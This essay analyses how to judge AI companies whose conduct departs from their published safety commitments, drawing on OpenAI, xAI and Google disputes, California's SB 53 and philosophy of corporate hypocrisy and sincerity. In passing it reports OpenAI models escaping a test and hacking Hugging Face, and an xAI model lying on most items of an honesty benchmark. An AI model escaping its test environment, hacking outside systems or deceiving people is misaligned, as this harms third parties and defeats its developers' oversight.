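# Judging companies whose conduct departs from their stated goals: default suspicion, motives and the weight of commitments

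## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies publish goals and promises on matters such as safety, privacy and pollution, and some later act against them. Customers, investors and regulators then have to decide how much to trust the next promise. For example, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy on dangerous capabilities from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, requires safeguards against misalignment (the model working against its developers' intentions) for large-scale deployment inside the company of any model with "High" cybersecurity capability. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said that the safeguards appeared to be missing, and OpenAI replied that its rule did not require them in this case (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s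 new AI safety law*). According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI published another policy in May, promising to rate each new model on four kinds of risk.

### Reliability, sincerity and ulterior motive

People who ask whether to believe OpenAI's new promise are usually asking whether the company will keep it, whether it meant the old one, and whether it had a different goal all along.

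Whether OpenAI will keep the promise is a question of reliability, meaning how likely a company is to do what it says, whatever its motives. A company whose managers think safety reports are useless may still publish every one on time because a regulator would fine it otherwise. Outsiders can rely on the reports but learn nothing from them about what the managers value.

A company is sincere if the values it expresses guide its decisions. A small laboratory that turns down contracts and delays launches over safety worries, but misses half its reporting deadlines because it has too few staff, is sincere but unreliable. A leader's conviction is not enough to show that a company is sincere. Elon Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, yet Fortune (2025) reported in July of that year that his company xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, after promising at a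 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Musk's fear may be entirely real, but xAI's sincerity depends on whether that fear shapes its launches, and the missing report is some evidence that it did not shape this one.

An ulterior motive is an undisclosed aim that explains a statement or act better than the aim given for it. Suppose a hotel puts a card in each bathroom asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, but heats its empty rooms all winter. A desire to save on laundry explains the card better than concern for the climate does. The hotel still does what it said it would and washes fewer towels.

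Imagining an undisclosed aim is much easier than showing that it explains more than the stated one. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came weeks after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation, but the hack also gave it a good reason to change its mind, and we can't tell these motives apart from the request alone.

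Lawyers mix these questions as readily as anyone else. In a single paragraph, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, that its assurances to the public were misleading, and that its culture puts growth above safety. One could check the allegation about policies by comparing their text with what OpenAI did, but checking the one about culture would require knowing who overruled whom inside the company, and why. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it is relevant to whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals, and hardly at all to whether it kept its word.

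### Commitments, breaches and revisions

A company can break a promise only if it has made one. A commitment is a public statement that a company will or will not do something, on which others may reasonably rely. An aspiration is a stated goal that the company does not promise to reach. An escape clause is a term in a commitment that sets out when the company may stop following it. A breach is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. A revision changes or withdraws a commitment before the company acts against it.

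The table below sorts five sentences. Meta's comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of company policies published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's come from its Preparedness Framework. The last is invented, because companies rarely call their own breaches breaches.

| Sentence | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, on a model that reaches its critical risk threshold and whose risk it cannot mitigate: "we will stop development" | Commitment | Meta names a condition and an act, so an outsider could in principle catch it failing to act |
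| OpenAI: "We expect to continuously improve our safeguards over time" | Aspiration | OpenAI gives no amount and no date |
| OpenAI, on a rival that releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards: "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Escape clause | OpenAI attaches conditions, among them a public acknowledgement and safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's |
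| OpenAI: "Going forward we will handle risks related to persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework" | Revision | OpenAI announces the change in a change log; it is a revision so long as OpenAI had not already stopped doing the work |
| Invented: "The model is available today, and its safety report will follow next month" | Breach, if the company had promised the report by launch | The company acts against a promise that it has not withdrawn |

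These classes do not rank conduct from good to bad. A company that withdraws a major safeguard with proper notice may do more harm than one that publishes a report three weeks late.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, often because the promise was vague. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without a safety report, although it had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports for major releases, according to Fortune (2025). In August, Fortune (2025) noted that a longer report had appeared in late June. If the pledge required a report at the time of release, Google was in breach for about three months; otherwise, it kept its promise late.

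Other disputes are about exceptions. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an xAI rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model. That exception would be an escape clause if xAI had written it into the rule, but an exception that a company first mentions when it needs one is only a defence.

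The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a borderline case between breaking a commitment and reading it differently. The table of safeguards in OpenAI's framework lists protection against misalignment for High cybersecurity capability without any condition about autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, includes the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI argues that it owes the safeguards only for models that can also operate independently over long periods. It concedes that the wording is "ambiguous" and says that it clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had listed these safeguards with a "probably", so OpenAI did not invent the doubt afterwards.

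The plainer reading still favours the watchdog, and OpenAI could have avoided the argument by revising the sentence before the launch. OpenAI's own reading also leaves it a good deal of discretion. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive evidence of High cybersecurity capability but assumed it as a precaution because it could not rule it out. On autonomy, OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test, yet it took proxy test results and its own experts' judgement as enough to show that the capability was absent.

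### Suspicion, distrust and disbelief

Forlini reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published none of the promised risk ratings for its three major releases since May. OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied with the law. A reader might respond with suspicion, distrust or disbelief, which people often confuse. Suspicion means wondering what motive explains the missing ratings, without having decided. Distrust means refusing to rely on the company, as when a business that buys the model stops planning around the ratings and runs its own tests. Disbelief means thinking a statement is false, in this case the statement that OpenAI complies with the law.

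Distrust and disbelief need different grounds. Four months without ratings are enough to justify distrust, at least about the ratings. Disbelief also requires knowing what the law demands and what OpenAI's policy obliges it to publish. Distrust does not imply an accusation, just as an auditor can count the cash without accusing the cashier of theft.

Some people adopt default suspicion, which here means a general policy of treating a stated motive as doubtful until there is positive evidence for it. The policy covers only motives, so someone can hold it and still rely on a company with a good record.

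### Base rates and likelihood ratios

How far should a missing report or a broken rule move an opinion? Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. It starts from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable group, before the facts of the case come in. It then needs a likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

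posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one finch in twenty in a garden belongs to a rare species and the rest to a common one. The prior odds that the next finch is rare are 1 to 19. A birdwatcher glimpses a white wing bar, which 80% of the rare birds have and 10% of the common ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. The wing bar is strong evidence, but the bird is still probably a common one, which people miss when they forget the base rate.

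Now the bird calls, and rare finches make that call four times as often as common ones. The odds that it is a rare finch become 32 to 19, a probability of about 63%. Multiplying again is valid only if, within each species, birds with the wing bar are no more likely to call than the rest. If adult males account for most of the wing bars and most of the calls, the birdwatcher has counted some of the evidence twice. Counting five newspaper articles about one missing safety report as five separate pieces of evidence would be the same mistake.

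With companies, the likelihood ratio depends on the question. A company that neglects its promises is much more likely to miss a report than one that takes care to keep them, so a missing report is strong evidence of unreliability. But an overworked company may be about as likely to miss a report as one with an ulterior motive. In that case the ratio is close to 1, and the missing report is almost no evidence of an ulterior motive.

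### Why AI safety is a pressing instance

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve allow for later changes.

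Much of AI safety depends on these texts, and the companies that write them also apply and revise them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". The company has decent reasons to keep revising it, since nobody knows in advance which capabilities will matter. But an outsider who relies on a framework is relying on the company's word about its own conduct, under rules the company can rewrite.

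By late 2026 the law had partly changed this. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write and publish a framework and comply with it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The state does not choose the framework's content. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that this minimum requirement is very low, since a company adopts a plan of its own choice and is honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

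The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. Its complaint about missing risk ratings is easier to check than its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the ratings in the published safety reports. OpenAI did assess the newer models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But The Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks OpenAI had promised to rate.

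SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The attack came out of OpenAI's own testing, and experts again asked whether the company had properly put in place its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment, which had been at issue in February (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents and better isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When the state sued in November, it named the unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on the front of its complaint. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026),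 but no court has yet tested the claims.

Companies still largely control revisions to their own commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, but a company can stay within the law by rewriting the framework before it acts. The Midas Project, writing about Anthropic's revision, calls this "a failure mode that current laws are unable to address".

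## Why a company's conduct may depart from its stated goals

Outsiders can often see that a company has broken or rewritten a safety rule, but rarely why. Other explanations may fit the facts just as well as the hypocrisy that critics are quick to allege or the circumstances that companies are quick to blame.

### Six explanations of one act

Suppose an AI company promises that outside experts will test every major model before release, then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The table lists six ways this could have happened.

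| Explanation | Definition | What happened at the company | Signs that point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocrisy | Words and acts conflict, and the conflict shows a vice such as posing as better than one is | Managers never looked for testers, but their advertisements praise the company's outside testing | The promise never had a budget or staff; the company still takes credit for it and criticises rivals for the same omission |
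| Weakness of will | The company still judges that it should keep the promise, and could keep it, but acts otherwise | Managers had hired testers for earlier models, but this time the launch team followed its old timetable and nobody stopped it | The company had made real efforts before; nobody inside defends the release |
| Change of mind | The company no longer accepts the goal | A tester leaked an earlier model, and managers decided that outside testing did more harm than good | Managers wrote down their reasons before the release; they hold to the new view when it costs them money |
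| Inability | The company tries to keep the promise, but something beyond its control prevents it | A government used emergency powers to order the release before the tests had finished | Outsiders can confirm the obstacle; the company resumes testing once it is gone |
| Disagreement inside the company | The people who made the promise do not control the act | The head of research made the promise, but the head of products, who controls releases, never accepted it | Managers contradict each other in public; staff resign or leak documents; some departments keep the promise and others do not |
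| A goal that permits the act | The goal, correctly read, never ruled the act out | The promise covered only "major" models, and under the company's published definition this one is minor | The definition is older than the dispute; the company applies it even when it is inconvenient |

Several of these explanations can be true together. For example, a company might release a product because its head of products overruled its head of research, which is disagreement, and then go on advertising its outside tests, which is hypocrisy. Evidence from before the release deserves the most weight, because once the public has noticed, a company has reason to apologise and hire testers whether or not it meant its promise.

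People can easily mistake a company's unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of keeping a promise for an inability to keep it. If the company's usual testers had fallen ill, it could not have tested the model on time, but it could still have kept its promise by waiting. The same is true of almost any promise not to do something until a condition is met. Inability is a better excuse for missing a target such as halving emissions, which may depend on suppliers and on technology that does not exist yet.

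Disagreement is a weak explanation on its own, since every large company employs people who dislike its promises. Who had the authority to decide also matters. If the head of products broke the company's rules to release the model, the manager acted against company policy, but if the rules gave the head of products the final say, the company shares the blame because it let its promise depend on someone who did not accept it.

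A company may also conclude after acting that its goal had permitted the act all along. In such cases, the date of the wording matters most. OpenAI has a better defence over GPT-5.3-Codex than xAI has over its coding model, because OpenAI relied on words already in its framework.

### Hypocrisy, weakness and changes of mind

Rossi, in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, defines hypocrisy more narrowly than failing to practise what one preaches. The broader definition would cover nearly every row of the table. On this account, people behave hypocritically when two of their acts or attitudes are inconsistent, the pair expresses values they hold or claim to hold, and it reflects badly on them because it shows one of four vices, or at least an attitude typical of those vices.

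A company can be inconsistent by telling regulators that a model is dangerous while telling customers that it is harmless, or by promising tests and skipping them. Its directors might also believe they delayed a launch for safety when the real reason was a shortage of chips. Even a company that has promised nothing can be inconsistent if it criticises others. Rossi argues that anyone who calls an act wrong is implicitly calling it wrong for everybody in relevantly similar circumstances, so a company that attacks a rival for releasing an untested model has accepted the same standard for itself.

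The four vices are pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency and partiality. Pretentious people knowingly pass themselves off as better than they are to gain something. Self-righteous people falsely see themselves as exemplary. Complacent people are unjustifiably satisfied with their own goodness, and partial people think that they or their favourites deserve treatment they would not extend to others. Only pretentiousness requires the hypocrite to know the truth, so a company can be hypocritical without lying. For example, a board is complacent if it signs a testing pledge and congratulates itself but never asks whether the tests took place.

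Rossi distinguishes hypocrisy from weakness of will by imagining a preacher who sincerely condemns homosexual sex and then has it himself. In one version he does so once, feels terrible, tells his congregation, resigns and stops condemning others. He is weak for acting against his values, but he is not a hypocrite. In another version he keeps doing it and feels guilty every time, but makes no serious effort to stop and goes on blaming other people. He is then a hypocrite as well as weak, because he demands that others take responsibility but does not take it himself.

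The preacher feels real guilt in both versions, so guilt alone does not clear him of hypocrisy. Rossi uses the case against the philosophers Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, who had distinguished hypocrites by their readiness to blame others but not themselves. Similarly, a company's apology after each missed test counts for little if nobody changes the procedure that caused the test to be missed.

Changes of mind are harder to judge. In Rossi's example, a geologist named Polly says that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral, then hears that the starting salary is $500,000. A few weeks later she has a job at BP and says that climate science turned out to be murkier than she thought. If the salary led her to read more and the reading honestly convinced her, it would be a fallacy to condemn her new opinion merely because money prompted the reading. But if she wanted the job, read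 selectively and persuaded herself that she had weighed the evidence fairly, she is a hypocrite, because she holds a flattering and false belief about her own reasoning.

Polly's friend sees the same things in both cases. Similarly, if a company drops an expensive promise just as a rival overtakes it, the timing alone doesn't show that its reasons are false. An observer would want to know whether its managers looked for evidence against the new view, and whether they act on that view when doing so loses them sales.

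Giving a false reason does not prove hypocrisy either. Rossi describes a partly fictional version of Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence in Nazi Germany, who turns against Hitler after witnessing massacres of Jews. He knows his fellow officers will not care about the massacres, so he tells them he objects to Hitler's warmongering. He has an ulterior motive, but it would be odd to call him a hypocrite. Proof that a company hid its reasons therefore shows that it deceived people, but a charge of hypocrisy also requires proof that it was posing as better than it is.

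Rossi's account is hard for outsiders to apply because it depends heavily on character. Rossi accepts that apology, self-criticism and compensation only sometimes show that no vice was at work. Ordinary judgement seems to depend on character too, since experiments that Rossi cites found that people were more likely to see hypocrisy when a statement came before the conduct that violated it than when it came after. One broken promise shows an inconsistency, but an observer usually needs to see how the company behaves over several decisions before calling that inconsistency a vice.

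### Weakness of will in a company

Weak-willed people judge that they should do one thing but do another. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, argues that anyone who thinks companies can be responsible for their actions should accept that companies can be weak-willed too. The main example is an invented company, Chairs 4 All, whose mission statement puts diversity in hiring and promotion among its highest priorities. Seven years later, an audit finds it less diverse than 90% of comparable companies, with no improvement on any measure. The company seems to have made the right judgement but failed to enforce it.

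The philosopher Peter French thought companies would rarely depart from their stated goals, because they can design procedures to override the weakness of their staff. Silver replies that companies often do not follow their own procedures. People usually give in to temptation by persuading themselves that it is justified, whereas companies are more likely to depart from their goals because executives announce a new plan while everyone else carries on with the old routine. This can happen even if none of the staff are weak-willed. A recruiter who sorts applications as she always has may not know that anyone wants her to do it differently.

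An observer could equally suspect that Chairs 4 All never meant its statement. Silver suggests looking at whether the company has a history of doing what it says, and whether the lapse fits the strategy it has followed in practice. If a company has spent years and a good deal of money testing its models, a convenient release without tests is out of character and looks like weakness. The same release from a company that has always put speed first is predictable, and makes its promise look empty.

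Silver also distinguishes weakness from accident by how often the lapse occurs and how much is at stake. A man who forgets his diet once has had an accident, but if he forgets it whenever there is chocolate in the room, he should have been more careful. We also expect more precautions when the stakes are higher, so a company that loses track of a test for a dangerous capability has less reason to call it an accident than one that misplaces an expenses form.

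### A company that yields to a rival

Suppose an AI company resolves to test each new model for three months. A rival then announces a launch for the following week, and the company cuts its tests to ten days to release at about the same time. Whether this is weakness of will depends largely on what its managers think when they shorten the tests.

If the managers still think that they should test for three months but cannot bear to come second, they are weak-willed according to most of the theories that Silver surveys. Either they acted on a strong desire against their judgement, or they never had enough desire to act on that judgement. They made a deliberate decision within a week, so the case does not fit the gradual drift that Silver thinks is the most common route in companies.

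They are more likely to say they reconsidered. They might argue that the market leader sets the industry's standard, so a careful company does more good by leading. That could be an honest change of mind. However, the philosopher Richard Holton, whose theory Silver summarises, thinks people are weak-willed when they reconsider a resolution inappropriately. We make resolutions so that we don't have to reopen a question whenever we are tempted.

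A company that already had rivals when it made its testing rule must have known that one of them might launch first, and the rule was of little use unless it held in that case. So if the managers have learned only what they could have foreseen, their reversal may well be weakness of will on Holton's theory, even if they sincerely believe the new argument. But reconsidering was reasonable if they have learned something important, such as that the last two months of tests never find anything.

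Silver doubts that companies talk themselves out of resolutions as often as people do, because a company has no train of thought and no psychological need to seem rational to itself. Competition may be an exception, because managers who shorten the tests have to justify it to staff, investors and journalists, which gives them a strong incentive to find a respectable argument.

Companies may also plead that competition left them no choice. Philosophers commonly separate weakness from compulsion by asking how far the person could have resisted, and Silver applies the same test to companies. Someone who bites his nails could strap down his hands, and a company could resist any competitive pressure if it were prepared to go bankrupt, but we do not expect either to go that far. If eleven more weeks of testing would have ruined the company, its plea has some force, although it can still be at fault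 for promising something it should have known it could not afford. If the delay would have cost a few per cent of the year's sales, the company gave in to pressure it could have resisted.

A testing rule may have an escape clause for competition, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. A company that meets the clause's conditions has not broken its promise, so there may be no weakness to explain.

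Silver thinks that wrongdoing from weakness deserves less blame than wrongdoing with full resolve. That may affect how angry we should be, but it gives customers no more reason to rely on the company, which will probably give way again when another rival launches. Silver recommends a more specific plan and a consistent set of policies rather than tighter control over employees. For this company, that would mean deciding in advance what to do when a rival launches first and who, if anyone, may shorten the tests.

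### Whether a company has motives at all

All of this treats companies as if they could judge, resolve and change their minds. Some philosophers think certain companies literally can, and others think this is a figure of speech.

French based the literal view on what he called corporate internal decision structures, the rules for who decides what in a company and how. On his view, the company acts when employees act in the roles these rules give them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit add that a group can reach judgements its members do not share. For example, a board might have a rule to release a model if, and only if, it has passed its safety tests and is secure against theft.

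| | Has it passed? | Is it secure? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two conditions and apply their rule, the company must release the model, although two of the three think it should not. If they vote directly on the release, the company refuses and contradicts its answers on the conditions. Either way, one cannot work out the company's position by asking what most directors think about the release.

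Pettit believes this can produce weakness of will in a company whose members are all conscientious. Directors B and C might obstruct a release that the board's own rule requires, because they think it is wrong. Silver thinks the case is too narrow to explain much corporate weakness, and questions whether it is weakness at all when people are acting on their own motives.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, describe a more ordinary way for a company's decisions to differ from its members' values. Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer, aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. When these aims conflict, its directors ask what Acme's priorities require, conclude that profit is more central, and vote to abandon the environmental aim, even though every one of them may care about the environment. They may also vote for a harmful plan because subordinates discarded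 the greener ones before the meeting. Acme's aims guide its actions and change in response to new information, much as a person's beliefs and desires do. Björnsson and Hess conclude that these aims are equivalent to beliefs and desires as far as rational action is concerned, and they see no reason why Acme would also need feelings.

Sceptics such as Hasnas and Velasquez, whose position Silver outlines, reply that only the members are responsible. They think that when we blame a company we are blaming some of its employees, even if we do not know which. On this view, "Acme wanted to save money" is a metaphor, and the directors who voted had motives of their own, such as keeping their seats. Björnsson and Hess agree that members act on their own preferences, but point out that a director who wants to keep her job need not want Acme to pollute.

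The example of Acme does not refute the sceptics, who can say that the directors chose to put profit first and should answer for it. The sceptics are also right that talking about "the company" can shield the people who made a decision. But the directors' private wishes explain little if their successors, under the same rules and bonuses, would vote the same way. To predict what a company will do, both sides can ask which considerations regularly decide its actions, without settling whether to call these the company's motives.

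This disagreement matters in practice when leaders change. The old chief executive's departure is a good reason to reassess the company if the motives were hers, but if they came from the company's rules and incentives, little changes until someone rewrites those.

### What it takes for a company to be sincere

*Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025) defines a company as sincere when it intends a statement or act to be taken as expressing certain values, and those values guide that statement or act through their normal role in its decisions. One of the paper's examples is Hobby Lobby, an American company that sought a religious exemption from a legal duty to pay for certain contraceptives for its employees. Critics of its sincerity cited its smuggling of historical artefacts from Iraq over nearly ten years, contrary to the Biblical rule against theft. Supporters cited its donations to religious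 organisations and its long practice of closing on Sundays. Both sides argued from the company's conduct, without needing to know its owners' private beliefs.

Rozeboom (2024), in *Corporate Moral Credit*, argues that we care about other people's feelings towards us largely as a sign that they will take us into account when they make decisions. This is a reply to the objection that companies cannot value anything because they have no feelings. A company can take people into account through its procedures. Suppose it requires managers to consult contractors on any policy that affects their private lives, and to override them only for very strong reasons. The chief executive likes the rule because he expects more innovation, the finance director likes it because fewer contractors will leave, and the staff follow it to earn their bonuses. The company then treats contractors with respect, even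 though no individual in it needs to respect them.

Such a rule counts as the company's own only if managers enforce it. They need not achieve perfect obedience, but they cannot let people break it openly without punishment. Rozeboom does not require pure motives either, so a company may also care about profit. But executives who adopted the rule for profit might drop it when it stopped being profitable. How they treat contractors when consultation is expensive is therefore better evidence of their motives than how they treat them when it is cheap.

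### Sincere founders and decisive sales targets

A company can also be insincere even if its founders are sincere. For example, researchers might start an AI company because they fear what careless developers could build, and mean it when they publicly promise not to release a model until their safety team is satisfied. As the company grows, they might hand release decisions to a committee of the heads of sales, products and finance, whose bonuses depend on quarterly sales. The committee can then refuse the safety team's requests for a delay.

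Over three years the company releases twelve models, and the safety team asks for a delay five times. The committee grants the two requests made in quarters when the company has already met its sales target and refuses the three made when sales are behind.

Five requests are a small sample. If the committee had granted two of them at random, it would have picked these two one time in ten. But the bonuses give its members a reason to decide this way, and the minutes might confirm that they acted on it, for instance by recording a long discussion of the sales target and one line on the safety team's findings.

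If sales do explain the pattern, concern for safety delays a release only when the delay would cost little in sales, and the company's promise is insincere on Rozeboom's definition. Replacing the founders with three people who cared nothing about safety would not change which models came out or when, as long as the committee and the bonuses stayed the same. Such people could also build a company in which safety does guide releases, if they gave the safety team a veto in order to win government contracts and then enforced it.

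One could also argue that the company is weak-willed, because Silver counts resolutions that clash with a company's other policies as a source of weakness. The two verdicts rest on different ideas of how a company resolves to do something. If an announcement by its leaders is enough, this company resolved to put safety first and failed. If a resolution has to be part of the company's decision procedures, as French's view suggests, only the founders resolved to put safety first. Silver would ask what anyone did to carry out the promise. The founders hired a safety team and listened to it, which suggests weakness, but they gave it no power, which suggests that the company never adopted the promise.

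The founders' reaction when an employee shows them the record of the five decisions would help to settle the matter. If they are appalled and give the safety team a veto, weakness is the kinder and probably the better explanation of the earlier releases, though they were also somewhat complacent in not checking. If they read the list, leave the committee as it is and keep quoting the promise to customers, they are claiming credit for a standard they know the company does not follow. That is pretentiousness in Rossi's sense, even if they still worry about dangerous AI.

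Outsiders would normally see the twelve releases but none of the five requests. A journalist who interviewed the founders would correctly conclude that they care about safety, but would learn almost nothing about the next release. The journalist would learn more by asking them who can stop a launch and when someone last did so in a bad quarter.

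## Default trust, default suspicion and the burden of proof

Most outsiders can't ask a company's founders who has the power to stop a launch, but they still have to decide how to treat what the company says about its motives. Some would believe it until they find a reason not to. Others think a company that has acted against its stated goals should have to prove that it means well.

### The argument for default suspicion

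Someone who favours default suspicion could argue as follows:

1. Companies gain from appearing to hold good goals.
2. Outsiders can seldom check whether a company really holds them.
3. This company has acted against a goal that it stated.
4. So outsiders should doubt its stated motive until it shows that the motive is real.

Companies gain from appearing to hold good goals. An AI company with a reputation for caution may find it easier to hire researchers and to persuade legislators that it needs no new rules. But a company that does care about safety also gains from saying so. Suppose half of all AI companies care about safety, and 95% of those that care publish a statement saying so, as do 90% of those that don't. Learning that a company has published the statement then raises the probability that it cares from 50% to about 51%, which is almost worthless as evidence in its favor but gives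 no reason to suspect it.

How well outsiders can check a company's conduct depends on what they are checking. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, imagines a resident who has heard that a local factory pollutes the water. She could believe the owner's public statements, read the evidence the owner gives to the regulator, or test the waste water herself. An AI company's customers have similar options. They can see whether a safety report is missing and test a released model themselves, but they have to take the company's word for most of what it does with a model internally.

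Outsiders can sometimes check only part of what they need to know. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when The Midas Project, a watchdog, asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the watchdog suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Only Google knew which model had produced the improvement that outsiders could measure.

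Motives are even harder to check, because complete test results wouldn't show why the company ran the tests. If a company could easily open its records and refuses without a good reason, the refusal is some evidence against it. Security and trade secrets are sometimes good reasons.

Only the third premise is about this company in particular. Without it, the argument would apply to every company at all times, and to the critics as well, since a watchdog attracts donations and a newspaper attracts readers by appearing to serve the public. A company's own conduct is a much better reason to single it out. But an act against a stated goal may result from a change of mind or a quarrel between departments, in which case it is weak evidence of whether the company had an ulterior motive.

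### From a reason to mislead to misleading

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if we also assume that companies usually mislead people when they would gain from it and are unlikely to be caught.

Suppose 100 companies each test a model for dangerous capabilities, and all of them would gain from announcing that their model passed. At 90 companies the model passes, and they say so. At the other ten it fails, but six of them announce a pass anyway. Six of the 96 announcements, or about 6%, are then false. Nearly all the announcements are true, even though every company had a motive to announce a pass and most of those whose models failed lied. If the models had failed at 60 companies, and 50 of those had announced a pass, then 50 of the 90 announcements, or about 56%, would be false.

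An incentive to deceive makes a falsehood probable only if the truth is often inconvenient and companies often give in to it. A company that has just broken a promise is more likely than most to have something inconvenient to explain, so it is more reasonable to question its explanation than to question everything companies say.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has described such an incentive. Under older versions of the policy, finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive slowdown. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He also says he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. His admission is easier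 to believe than his denial because it is awkward for Anthropic, whereas the denial protects the company. But the admission doesn't prove the denial false, and testing the denial would require looking at the evaluations in which the result was close.

The argument for default suspicion justifies doubting a company's stated motive if "doubt" means not treating the motive as established. It justifies this nearly as well for companies with clean records. To conclude that the stated motive is probably false, someone must also show how often companies in this position mislead people.

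### Pressure from investors

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, gave a different reason for pessimism, arguing that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

Hermle and Leicht argue that only giant technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for the chips that the most advanced models require. These backers want the highest return and can take their money and chips to a competitor, so a company whose safety policy costs them a great deal must drop the policy or fall behind. One of their examples is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reinstated him within days, after Microsoft, the company's main backer, came close to hiring away most of the staff. Hermle and Leicht added that nobody outside a company can make it keep its safety policy.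 California's SB 53 has since partly changed that, although a company can still rewrite its policy before departing from it.

Very little of this depends on what anyone at the company secretly wants. Hermle and Leicht say that the staff who write the policies need not have bad intentions, and that people who blamed OpenAI's troubles on a uniquely deceptive Altman missed the point. Hermle begins *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own…* with "Leading AI labs seek profits. That's fine."

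If Hermle and Leicht are right, founders who fear AI and founders who only pretend to fear it will drop an expensive safety policy at about the same point. The harder the pressure is to resist, the less anyone can learn from a dropped policy about why the company adopted it. Their argument is a good reason to expect companies to break or withdraw promises, and a reason not to infer ulterior motives when they do.

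It does bear on sincerity in Rozeboom's sense, because safety does not guide a company if its investors decide every expensive conflict. Hermle and Leicht also suggest that safety policies help companies that care only about profit, because the policies reassure legislators and give the industry a say in later laws. That gives companies a possible ulterior motive. But a company that was worried about safety would publish much the same policy, so the policy itself isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

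The prediction that companies will drop such policies "easily" is probably too strong. Investors backed OpenAI when it capped their profits, and backed Anthropic although it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A company that drops a safety policy looks untrustworthy to customers and recruits, and it may face claims that it misled investors. Backers would also lose money after a serious accident, so they have some reason to want caution. The argument is most convincing for safeguards that cost the company a lot and mainly benefit other people.

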